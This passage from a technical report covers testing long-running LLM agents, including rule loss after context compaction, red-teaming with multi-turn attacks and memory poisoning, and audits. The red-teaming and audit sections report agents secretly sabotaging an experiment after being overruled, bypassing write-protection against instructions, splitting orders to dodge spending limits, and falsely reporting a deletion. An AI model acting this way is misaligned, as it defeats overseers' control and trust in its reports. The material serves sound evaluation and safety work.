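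Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by assuming a constant but unknown failure rate and a tester with no prior knowledge of it. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time t is t₀ / (t₀ + t). One three-week run of the purchasing agent without failure would therefore give a 50% chance of another three weeks without failure, and about a 5% chance of a year without failure. For a 95% chance of three more weeks without failure, the tester would need 57 failure-free weeks, or 19 runs.

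Other evidence can help, but only a little. If a developer's last eight products all met their reliability targets, a similar calculation by Littlewood and Strigini gives the ninth a 90% chance of meeting its target. The calculation assumes the ninth product resembles the others, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

Redundancy is another way around the limit, but multiplying failure rates can overstate its benefit when failures are correlated. If an agent breaks a rule in 1 deployment in 100, and a second agent checking it misses 1 violation in 100, multiplying gives 1 undetected violation in 10,000 deployments. Butler and Finelli warned against this kind of multiplication, citing an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence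 would predict. LLM agents may be more prone to this, since Rabanser and colleagues note that they often share training data and fail in correlated ways.

The same arithmetic applies to agents, but an office purchasing agent doesn't need aircraft-level reliability. The agent is also slow, and Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If simulated colleagues reply at once and each step takes ten seconds, a three-week deployment takes 100 minutes to run. Running 3,000 deployments, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, takes about two days on 100 parallel copies. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in a million would take nearly six years on the same 100 copies.

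Those 3,000 deployments would contain 9 billion tokens of catalogue pages, emails and order confirmations. Most of these would be simulated, and the remaining doubt is about that simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after 20 years and found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They thought their basic message still held, but that testing was now often limited by whether one could trust the test harness and the program that judges the results. In the terms used here, the main limit had moved from sample to reach and criterion. They also denied others' claims that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show.

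These doubts are larger for agents than for aircraft software. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the classical definition of reliability needs a clear notion of failure, a known distribution of demands and specified operating conditions, and argue that agents currently lack all three. For the purchasing agent, a developer can define failure as a breach of any of the manager's rules, but predicting what colleagues will ask for or what suppliers' pages will contain is much harder. The 3/n bound therefore applies only to deployments like the simulated ones, and to the version of the agent that the developer tested. If the model or harness changes, the developer has to redo much of the testing.

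## Unit tests and integration tests

A unit test of the purchasing agent takes seconds, and an integration test takes perhaps a few minutes. Either must start from a prepared state to detect a failure that depends on weeks of history.

### Units in an agent

In ordinary software, a unit is usually one function. An agent's harness contains many such units, including the order tool and the parser, which extracts the tool's name and arguments from the model's reply. Kohl and colleagues suggest tests for several of these components. For memory, they suggest writing an entry and reading it back, then checking whether one user can open another's entries. For a searchable document store, they suggest sending empty queries, very long queries and special characters. These components should give the same output every time, so one run of each test is enough.

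Tests like these can all pass while the purchasing agent corrupts its own accounts. If the model mistakenly logs a $90 order as $9, the memory tool correctly stores and returns the 9.

A tester can also treat parts of the model's work as units. One is the summarizer, meaning the model together with the prompt that asks it for a summary. A test can give it a long history and check whether the summary keeps the rule about outside email. Another unit is a single decision. The tester writes out everything the model would see at one moment (the system prompt, the twelfth summary, the day's steps, a request for a $60 keyboard) and checks whether the model's next action is to place the order. This can test a decision from week three without running the earlier weeks, but the tester has to guess what the model would see by then.

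Developers leave much of this untested. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined ten widely used open-source agents, including OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant. They focused on the harness code that handles the model's output, for example by parsing a tool request or deciding whether to allow it. On average, the projects' own tests ran only 44% of the lines of this code. When Xiong and colleagues planted small faults in it, one at a time, the tests caught 34% of them on average, from 4% in the worst project to 71% in the best. Coverage of the projects as a whole was only slightly better, at 49% of lines, so testing seems to be thin in general.

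The paper also presents a tool that uses a language model to write tests for this code. It found 122 bugs in the ten agents, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper came out. Its tests detected only 43 of 250 bugs that developers had already found and fixed, though the best existing test generator detected two.

### What integration adds

Two units can each pass their own tests and still produce errors when combined. For example, if the catalogue tool returns prices per pack and the code that keeps the monthly total expects prices per box, the total will be wrong from the first order. An integration test that places one order and then reads the total would detect this.

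*How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, a guide for practitioners, recommends checking a tool call at several points. If a customer asks an agent to cancel an order, the test should confirm that the agent chose the cancellation tool, passed the right order number, got a success response and changed the order's status before telling the customer it was cancelled. The guide adds that a valid call can still be wrong if the user never approved the action.

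Anthropic is more cautious about checking each step. Its engineers found that tests requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls break too easily, because agents find valid solutions that nobody foresaw, so they often prefer to grade the result. This is reasonable for measuring ability, but it can hide failures that emerge over long deployments, as the benchmark runs by Salle and colleagues show.

Salle and colleagues varied how often the harness compacted an agent's history during long tasks such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program. The GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and no more than two at the highest. GPT-5.4 scored about the same even in runs with 16 or more compactions, but its summaries of the rebuilding task omitted an average of 1.76 of the task's three rules. Salle and colleagues attribute this to where the information was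 stored. The goal never changed and the agent's work was on disk, so it could reread most of what compaction had discarded, but the rules were not in any file. A test that graded only the finished program would have passed the harness despite these omissions.

Scores did drop with some combinations of models. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, wrote the summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced papers about as well as before, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18. Testing the Haiku summarizer only with Opus would have missed both drops.

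### Repeated trials

A single pass is weak evidence when a test includes the model. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing whether a change has made an agent worse, points out that testers also can't rely on comparing the output with one correct answer, so they must estimate the probability of passing. Huo and colleagues note that general-purpose test frameworks have no built-in way to express this. They call for "distributional assertions", which are checks on many runs at once, such as "at least 98 of 100 summaries contain the email rule".

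Testers use two measures to describe repeated trials:

- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds
- pass^k is the probability that all k trials succeed

If each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, pass@8 is nearly 100% and pass^8 is 43%. Anthropic recommends pass@k where one success is enough, such as when a programmer can run several proposed fixes and keep one that works, and pass^k where users expect the agent to get it right every time. Rule-following clearly calls for pass^k, because if eight people a day ask the purchasing agent for something over $100, it has to refuse all eight.

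Success rates differ between tasks, so a tester should calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 90%, but its average pass^8 is 58%.

Estimating pass^k also takes far more than k trials. If an agent succeeds in nine out of ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 55% to 99.7%, so pass^8 could be anything from 1% to 98%.

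The choice between the two measures matters most when a test decides whether a new version is released. *Building an internal agent*, an account of testing a company's own agent, reports that the results were too unsteady to block releases and considers counting a test as passed if the agent succeeded "at least once in three tries", which is pass@3. A version that emails outsiders in half its trials would pass such a test 88% of the time. A test for a prohibited action should require the agent to avoid it in all three trials, and preferably in many more.

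Even a high pass^k is weak evidence of how an agent will perform in a long deployment, because each of the k trials starts fresh. When an agent handles eight requests in one session, its history already contains the first seven when it reaches the eighth. Its chance of handling all eight correctly equals p^8 only if that history doesn't affect its performance.

Anthropic's guidance on building a set of tests mostly covers smaller failures. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which is enough early on, when each change to an agent has a large effect. It separates capability tests, which an agent should mostly fail at first, from regression tests, which check that the agent can still do what it used to and which it should pass nearly every time. It also recommends testing both cases where the agent should act and cases where it shouldn't. A purchasing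 agent that refuses every order would pass any test of the $100 limit, so the tests need to include orders it should place.

A faulty grader can also cause a low score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After an Anthropic researcher fixed this and other faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. Anthropic's engineers don't trust a score until someone has read some of the transcripts.

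### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues wanted to know whether agents had become more reliable as well as more capable, and defined twelve measures to find out:

| Dimension | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | whether repeated runs of a task agree in outcome, kinds of action, order of actions, and cost |
| Robustness | how much success drops with tool faults, changed data formats, or reworded instructions |
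| Predictability | how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success (three measures) |
| Safety | how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a 90% success rate on every task scores 0.64. Consistent failure scores 1 because Rabanser and colleagues wanted to separate reliability from ability, and a developer can plan around an agent that fails the same tasks every time. With only five runs per task, the measure tends to be a bit too high. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0, because chance produces uneven splits.

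The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 airline tasks that remained after checking and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA.

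Consistency was the weak point, as agents that could solve a task often failed it on another try. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Across runs, an agent tended to choose similar actions but in a different order. Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but many did worse when instructions were reworded. Recent models broke fewer rules in the airline tasks, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

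These results probably make the agents look slightly steadier than they would be in use, because Rabanser and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness in the model's output wherever the provider let them, though the newest models they tested already have successors. More importantly for this report, they ran only separate short tasks and left reliability over long, stateful work to future research. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that systems which keep memory or act on the outside world also need tests of recoverability and governability, which presumably means whether people can undo the system's mistakes and keep it under control.

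### The compaction experiment

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) shows that short tests can reveal a lot about a long deployment when the tester knows what to look for. In each session of its benchmark, ConstraintRot, the agent receives a rule, works through a series of ordinary tasks, and then gets a request to do what the rule forbids. In some sessions, the harness compacts the history just before that request. The request includes all the information the agent needs, so missing information can't explain a refusal. A program then checks the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an email to an address outside the company. The tools are simulated, so violations cause no real harm.

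Two of the nine rules are almost the same as the purchasing agent's. Five are organisational rules, which a model has no reason to follow unless someone tells it to, and four are safety norms that models tend to follow anyway. The last column gives the rise in violations after compaction, compared with sessions where the agent could still see the rule:

| Forbidden action | Type | Rise (percentage points) |
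|---|---|---|
| Writing an email in a language other than English | organisational | 67 |
| Emailing someone outside the company | organisational | 62 |
| Sending a status report by email | organisational | 43 |
| Buying something for more than $100 | organisational | 43 |
| Deploying outside the approved region | organisational | 33 |
| Deleting a production database | safety | 14 |
| Reading a secret access key | safety | 10 |
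| Revealing a customer's social security number | safety | 0 |
| Turning off security logging | safety | 0 |

Chen ran seven models under seven conditions, with three sessions per task, for a total of 1,323 sessions, or 189 per condition. Without the rule, agents took the action it prohibits in 47% of sessions. They never took it when the rule was in context, but they did in 30% of sessions after one compaction.

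After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke the rules in 59% of sessions, GPT-5.4-mini in 41%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, and GLM-5.1 in none. DeepSeek did worse after compaction than with no rule (59% against 37%), and Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it. But this difference, 16 sessions against 10 out of 27 each, could easily be chance. Over all seven models, violations were less common after compaction than with no rule.

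The evidence for the main effect is much stronger. When Chen repeated the experiment on five of the models with twice as many sessions per task, violations rose by 37 points (95% confidence interval: 31 to 43).

To test whether the missing rule caused the violations, Chen had another language model read the compacted histories and judge whether the rule was still there. Agents committed no violations in the 90 sessions where the rule remained, but committed violations in 38% of the 315 sessions where it was gone. These figures include sessions with an adversary, who controlled some of the text the agent read and used it to push the rule out of the summary. A simple keyword search agreed with the judge on 83% of the sessions they both covered and gave nearly the same violation rates.

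This comparison alone can't prove the cause, because careful models might both write better summaries and behave better. So Chen tested GLM-5.1 and changed only the summary. GLM violated the rule 60% of the time when the summary lacked it, but never after the rule was put back into the same summary. It also committed no violations with an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so length wasn't the cause, at least at that modest length.

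Violations of organisational rules rose by an average of 50 points, about eight times the 6-point rise for safety norms. A model trained to refuse to reveal social security numbers will refuse whether or not its summary mentions them, so the gap doesn't mean that summaries preserve safety norms better. A developer who tests a long-running agent only with obviously dangerous requests will therefore see almost no decline, even though the summary may already have dropped the organisation's rules.

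### Which model writes the summary

Many harnesses let one model write the summaries and another act on them. Chen crossed three models in both roles, using the five organisational rules. Each figure is the share of 15 sessions with a violation:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

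GLM looked like the safest agent in the main experiment. It broke the rules in 7% of these sessions when it used its own summaries, but in 53% when it used DeepSeek's, so its good record came largely from how it summarizes.

Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the agent. The summarizer's effect is well supported, since GLM's summaries kept violations at 13% or below for all three agents. But the agent also seems to matter. Given DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke the rules in 14 of 15 sessions and Claude in five of 15, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance even with so few sessions. Smaller gaps in the table, such as 53% against 47%, are a difference of one session and aren't meaningful.

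Results also depend on the rest of the harness, so a model's results in one harness are a poor guide to its results in another. When Chen used LangMem, a published component that summarizes an agent's history, GLM broke the rules in 14 of 20 sessions, although its summaries in Chen's own harness had retained the rules. In another framework, which simply discards the oldest messages, DeepSeek broke the rule every time.

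Chen's set-up was harsh because it deliberately used very short summaries. When Chen lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Harnesses that allow longer summaries should do better than Chen's headline figure.

But the histories were short too, only a few thousand tokens, and rules seem to survive less often when histories are longer. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into histories of different lengths while keeping the summaries about the same size. With the best open-weight summarizer they compared, about 90% of the rules survived in one set of 10,000-token histories, but under 40% survived at 100,000 tokens. The average across all the summarizers and kinds of history they tried was 17%. Most of those summarizers were small models, and the survival rate with GPT-5.4-mini ranged from 7% to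 98% depending on the kind of history.

### Re-inserting the rule

In Chen's remedy, Constraint Pinning, the harness keeps the rules in a separate list that compaction never touches. After every compaction, it copies them word for word back into the agent's input and checks that they are there. In the main experiment, this reduced violations to zero for all seven models. It added about 47 tokens per compaction.

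Pinning the rules didn't make the agents less likely to complete permitted requests, either. Chen gave three models such requests, including an email to a colleague and a purchase under the limit. The models completed 99% of them when the rules were pinned and 90% when the rules were just part of the conversation.

Someone has to add each rule to the list, even one that a manager mentions in passing. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy out any lasting instruction. Its list captured over 90% of the rules in all three settings. With the list added to the summary, a model chose the permitted option in 93% to 96% of multiple-choice questions about the rules, compared with about 54% without the list.

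Pinning a rule doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. The email experiment by Wang and colleagues showed that an agent can break a rule that is in its context, and Chen found that a message posing as an update from the operator could sometimes override a pinned rule. Pinning the $500 limit also doesn't give the purchasing agent a record of what it has already spent.

Pinning also makes it easier to test whether a rule is still in the input. An ordinary unit test can check in one run, without a judge, that the harness has copied the fixed sentence. If the rule is left to a summary, whether it appears varies from run to run, and a judge may have to decide whether a paraphrase counts.

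### Cheap tests for known mechanisms

Chen's results suggest two tests for any agent that relies on compaction. The unit test gives the summarizer a long history with a rule near the top and checks whether the summary keeps the rule. The integration test starts the agent from that summary and checks whether it follows the rule when given a request the rule forbids. The developer repeats the integration test for each pairing of summarizer and agent they might use.

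Both take little compute. Summarizing a 200,000-token history 100 times requires reading 20 million tokens, compared with about 60 million for a single three-week run of the purchasing agent, which takes 600 steps averaging perhaps 100,000 input tokens each.

The unit test should also summarize earlier summaries, as the real harness does. If each compaction has a 2% chance of losing the email rule and the rule never comes back, there is a 22% chance that it will be gone after twelve compactions. Chen saw violations rise from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction.

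But a developer has to suspect the summarizer before writing either test. Wang and colleagues ran the experiment that explains this failure only after a reported incident in February 2026, when an OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta AI's alignment director, even though she had told it to confirm before acting.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case in a heavily tested product. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that when a user resumed a session after more than an hour, the harness would delete the model's older reasoning once, to save time. Because of a bug, the harness kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued to work, but with less and less record of why it had made earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself.

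The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Other changes Anthropic was testing at the time hid the bug in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week, and the fix came out on April 10.

In hindsight, the missing unit test needed only a few lines. It would load a saved session, set the last activity to two hours ago, run three more turns with prewritten replies, and check that the input to the third still includes the reasoning from the first. Presumably nobody wrote it because nobody imagined that the deletion could repeat.

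Automated code review may find such mechanisms before users complain. Anthropic later gave its automated code reviewer the faulty change and the surrounding code. The reviewer found the bug when running on Claude Opus 4.7 but missed it on Opus 4.6. This is only weak evidence that models could propose tests that people fail to think of, because it involves a single bug and Anthropic already knew where it was.

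### Four failures of the purchasing agent

The misread prices are the easiest case, since a large enough unit test can measure the error rate directly. If the model misreads 30 of 3,000 known prices, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 0.7% to 1.4%. The chance of at least one misreading among the agent's 60 prices is then between 33% and 58%. To allow for context rot, the test should present the catalogue pages with as much other input as the agent will have in deployment. An integration test can then check that the price on the page matches the price in the log and on the order.

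In the supplier email example, the tester repeatedly runs the summarizer through twelve rounds and collects the summaries that lack the rule. The next test starts the agent from those summaries and asks it to get a quote. Together, the two tests let the tester estimate the failure rate without running the agent until day eleven. Suppose the rule is missing in 22% of the runs, and the agent then writes to the supplier 40% of the time. If such a request comes up once after the rule is lost, about 9% of deployments would contain a forbidden email.

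Unit tests of the order tool would not catch the three $80 headset orders, because the tool should accept an $80 order. An integration test that asks a fresh agent for $240 worth of headsets would reveal the split, provided the grader adds up the orders that belong to one request. If the agent places the orders over eight days, the tester has to write a history that already includes the first two and check what the agent decides about the third. The result also depends on the summarizer, because an agent whose summary omits the first two orders cannot know that it is splitting a request.

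In the toner case, two agents each order a cartridge for the same printer, and testing either agent alone would not reveal the failure. The tester has to run both together, with the same message and a shared supplier account, and vary the delay between them, because the second agent may see the first one's order if it checks late enough. This test takes a few minutes, but a developer who thinks of the purchasing agent as the whole system has no reason to include the other agent, which works for the floor above.

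## Adversarial red-teaming

A developer needs some idea of what causes a failure before writing a quick test for it. Red-teaming requires less foresight because the red team searches for inputs that make the agent fail and adjusts its approach based on how the agent responds. A successful attempt reveals a weakness, possibly one that nobody suspected.

Red-teaming exercises can last for one message, many turns of conversation or weeks of live operation. Usually an attacker puts pressure on the agent, for example by lying to it as a user or planting a web page for it to read, but some testers give agents ordinary work that contains an obstacle and watch how the agents respond.

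### Existence and frequency

A single successful attack proves that a failure can happen. The stated aim of *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) was to show that failures can happen, and it did not estimate how often they do.

The same red-team result can correspond to different failure rates in deployment, depending on how often the agent meets such an input. Suppose a red team finds a text that makes the purchasing agent leak the office's price list in 19 of 20 runs. If one supplier page in 10,000 contains such a text and the agent opens 200 pages in three weeks, the chance of a leak is about 2%. If a competitor is targeting this office, the chance is closer to 95%.

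Test sessions without failures put an upper bound on the failure rate in similar sessions. Failed attacks are harder to interpret. They are a sample of what the attackers thought of, so they don't put a bound on the failure rate in ordinary office work.

### Automated audits with Petri

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that automates much of this search. A researcher describes a situation to test in a short "seed instruction". An auditor model turns it into a scenario, plays the user and simulates the results of the target model's tool calls. The auditor can also roll the conversation back and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception.

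Petri's first release covered 14 models and 111 seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 seeds and two auditors, giving 362 transcripts per model. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores depend on how many of the seeds could bring out a given behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". Results also depend on the auditor. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reported widely different rates of compliance with harmful requests for DeepSeek V4 Flash depending on whether GPT-5.6 or Grok 4.5 was the auditor.

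The individual failures that Petri finds are better evidence than its scores. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a scenario in which a project lead overrules an agent's objection to an AI experiment. In 11 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment or its records while presenting the work as legitimate. In eight more, it interfered but told the team. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one run.

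Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce failures, partly by trying them on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they treat these rates as evidence about the scenarios tested, not as a ranking of models. Even for this one scenario, the rate is uncertain: 11 out of 20 runs gives a 95% confidence interval of 34% to 74%. A model that never secretly interfered in 20 runs could still do so in up to 14% of runs.

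Petri's newer add-on, Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, runs the target inside a real coding harness, with its real system prompt and tool definitions, while the auditor still simulates the tool results. This matters for long deployments because the harness compacts the context. But the audits in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) are short, stopping after 30 auditor turns. If each turn were one step, 30 turns would cover less than a day of the purchasing agent's work.

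### What more turns add

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compared fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and found a difference in 30-turn audits but not in 10-turn ones. The paper suggests that short conversations rarely build up enough pressure, but does not test this explanation.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, provide more data on attacks that take many turns. Their benchmark has 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments, such as a web shop and an office workspace. An attacking model adapts to the agent's behaviour over a limited number of turns. These are the success rates against three of the six models they tested:

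| Type of attack | Most turns allowed | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading the agent to do a harmful task | 7 | 60% | 46% | 27% |
| Building a harmful task from harmless-looking tool calls | 20 | 95% | 96% | 73% |
| Gradually shifting the agent's goal | 15 | 74% | 16% | 5% |
| Adding a harmful task to a legitimate one | 5 | 22% | 43% | 0% |
| Planting false memories | 12 | 51% | 67% | 39% |

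For the fourth type, Jiang and colleagues also tried a conventional attack with a single injected message. It succeeded 2% of the time against GPT-5.1, compared with 22% for the longer attack. The longer attack did only slightly better against Gemini, at 43% compared with 41%, and neither attack succeeded against Claude.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the longer attack also adapted to the agent and took a different approach. More turns also give an attacker more attempts. An attack with a 2% chance per attempt would succeed about 10% of the time in five independent attempts, even if the agent's history made no difference. Jiang and colleagues found that success rose with the number of turns allowed, but that could also reflect either the agent's history or the extra attempts. Comparing five turns in one session with five fresh single-turn sessions would help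 separate the two.

The results on chains of tool calls are more useful here because the violation lies in the sequence of calls rather than in any single call. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never carried out the injected tasks, but it completed 73% of the harmful chains. Adding a safety reminder to the system prompt cut the success rate of persuasion against it from 27% to 7%, but cut that of harmful chains only from 73% to 58%. Presumably a reminder helps less when each call looks permitted. All three models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

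### Attacks that outlast a session

An attack can also leave something in stored memory that affects a later session. Chu surveyed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that evaluated attacks across sessions. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), published in November, does so with 288 cases.

Each case has two sessions. In the first, the agent encounters an instruction from someone with no authority to set rules, and the testers check whether the instruction enters the agent's memory. They then remove the original text and give the agent a legitimate task in a new session. In one example, the user asks for a routine expense summary. The records name Northstar Travel as the company to be reimbursed, but the agent names Harbor Clearing because it follows an instruction in a note from the earlier session.

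Across four agent-model combinations, agents followed the false rule in 59% to 76% of the cases where external content had planted it in memory. In 56% of cases, on average, they followed it, completed the task and showed no odd behaviour, such as loops or contradictions. A grader that checked only whether the expense summary was complete would have passed those runs.

These rates exclude cases where the agent never stored the rule. If an agent stored one false rule in five and followed 70% of those it stored, the attack would work 14% of the time. The first session also included an explicit request to adopt a working convention, which probably made the agent more likely to store the rule.

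*MemHarmBench* shows that a failure can carry over from one session to the next, but it doesn't simulate the weeks in between. Over three weeks, the purchasing agent might overwrite a false entry or use it in dozens of orders.

### Weeks with live agents

*Agents of Chaos* comes much closer to a real deployment. Shapira and colleagues set up six agents with OpenClaw, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to a chat server and memory files that lasted between sessions. The agents could also edit their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with them, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

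The paper presents eleven case studies of failures and five attempts that the agents resisted. One agent, Ash, gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and then the contents of nine. Ash also disabled its email client to protect another person's secret and reported that it had deleted the secret. Its owner could still see the message in the online mailbox. A tester who kept only Ash's report would have missed this, so the record needs to include the state of outside systems.

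Several of these failures took only one conversation, so a shorter exercise could have found them, but others depended on time. When a researcher had two agents keep answering each other, the exchange lasted at least nine days. It used only about 60,000 tokens, less than a third of what the purchasing agent reads in a day, but one of the agents also set up a scheduled job with no end date.

In another case, Ash published an account of its first week that named six researchers without their consent. One of them used this breach to demand larger and larger concessions. Ash removed names from its memory, agreed to leave the server and stopped responding to other users, until its owner told it to stay. A newly deployed agent would have had no breach to make amends for. Ash committed the breach during ordinary work, before the researcher began making demands.

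The agents ran live for two weeks but worked independently for only part of that time, because people initiated most of their actions and scheduled tasks often failed to run. The team also upgraded OpenClaw partway through, so the later failures came from a slightly different system.

The Wall Street Journal ran a similar exercise in 2025, designed by Anthropic's red team, with an agent that resembles the purchasing agent. The agent, Claudius, stocked and ran a kiosk in the newsroom for three weeks. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, it started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own.

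The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that the kiosk lost more than $1,000. Claudius, the kiosk agent, gave away nearly all its stock, and Claudius and its supervising agent both accepted a fake board resolution from the staff. The Decoder suggests the context window as one possible cause. But journalists were manipulating the agent throughout, so the losses can't show how it would have performed in its third week with honest customers.

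### From attackers to ordinary use

If determined attackers cannot break an agent, it is tempting to conclude that ordinary use won't either. The argument relies on two premises:

1. Attacks include every pressure that ordinary use puts on an agent.
2. Attackers search for failures harder than ordinary users, who aren't searching at all.

An attacker could in principle send every message that a colleague might send, but attackers mostly vary the inputs and seldom build up weeks of history. They can also easily miss ordinary conditions. A red team that never took a break of more than an hour would not have triggered the Claude Code bug that deleted the model's reasoning, because the bug affected only sessions that a user resumed after more than an hour. In the email experiment on compaction, an agent deleted emails without approval after the testers asked it only to continue.

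Attackers probably search harder than ordinary users, but they look for failures that someone would want to cause. They are less likely to look for small errors, such as misreading a price by two dollars, because nobody gains much from causing them. Ordinary use also covers far more situations. Twenty researchers testing full time for two weeks put in 200 working days. If 10,000 offices adopt the purchasing agent, they put in 10,000 working days on the first day, fifty times as many.

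Resistance to bad requests may also be a poor guide to how an agent behaves without them. Lynch and colleagues ran another scenario in which a company founder asks the agent to help conceal a suspicious payment. The table compares how often six models tampered with company records in that scenario with how often they interfered, openly or secretly, in the AI experiment, where nobody had asked them to:

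| Model | Tampered with records | Interfered with the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Grok did worst of these six in the first scenario and best in the second. Two scenarios are too few to establish a general pattern, but a developer who had tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 only with the dishonest founder would have had no warning of how it behaved in the experiment.

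*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) found that smaller breaches also occur in ordinary coding work. In one scenario, an agent discovers that a file it needs to change is write-protected. Kimi K3 sometimes bypassed the protection, even after the project's instructions explicitly prohibited it. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so once the prohibition was added.

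A red team can be given an older agent or more time. Lim and Neo's auditor takes over partway through a real coding session and continues for at most three exchanges. In the scenario with the AI experiment, the system prompt tells the agent that it has worked on the project for two months, but the agent starts fresh and reads about its invented past in old messages. In *Agents of Chaos*, the researchers had two weeks.

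This reply improves red-teaming but weakens the original argument, because a failed attack is now evidence only about the agent histories the team tested. If summaries drop the purchasing agent's email rule in one deployment out of ten, a red team that tests a single three-week-old agent will probably get one that still has the rule.

The argument is therefore most convincing for failures that need only the right input, such as an agent leaking a price list on its first morning, and much weaker for failures that depend on what happened to the agent over the previous weeks.

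### Red-teaming the purchasing agent

Red-teaming helps little in detecting misread prices. Attackers might find a page layout that the agent misreads nearly every time. That failure would be worth fixing, but finding it would not reveal that the agent also misreads 1% of ordinary prices.

In the supplier email case, a red team testing a fresh agent may well give up after an afternoon of refusals, because the agent still has the manager's rule. If the team tests agents from the third week, some of which have lost the rule, an ordinary request for a quote might be enough to cause the failure. Most of the work would then be producing those agents, since each one must first go through three weeks of simulated office work.

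Red-teaming has an advantage with the three $80 headset orders, because an attacker trying to buy $240 worth of headsets without approval knows the intended total. The *AgentLAB* results suggest that such an attack would often work. A successful attack would show that the agent can be led into splitting a purchase, though in the original example the colleague only asked for headsets and the agent split the order by itself.

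To find the duplicate toner order, a red team would have to test both agents at once. Microsoft reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection in a simulated marketplace, but that even GPT-5 struggled in a network of agents, where a single malicious message could spread. These were different models in different tests, so the network may not fully explain the difference. The duplicate order involves no malicious message, so a red team would find it only by sending both agents an ordinary request and comparing their orders, which a team looking for attacks has little reason to do.

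## Policy compliance checks

A policy compliance check looks for policy violations in a record of what an agent did, which can come from a quick test, a red-team exercise or live use. Unlike a red team, it doesn't have to provoke the failure. The check defines what counts as a failure, but it can only find failures that occurred during the recorded run. For example, if a purchasing agent would first send a supplier a prohibited email on day eleven, a check on a test that stops on day ten will miss it.

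### From a written rule to a check

The simplest check examines one action at a time. For the manager's rule against emailing people outside the company, a program compares each recipient's address with the company's domain. It doesn't need a record of earlier emails.

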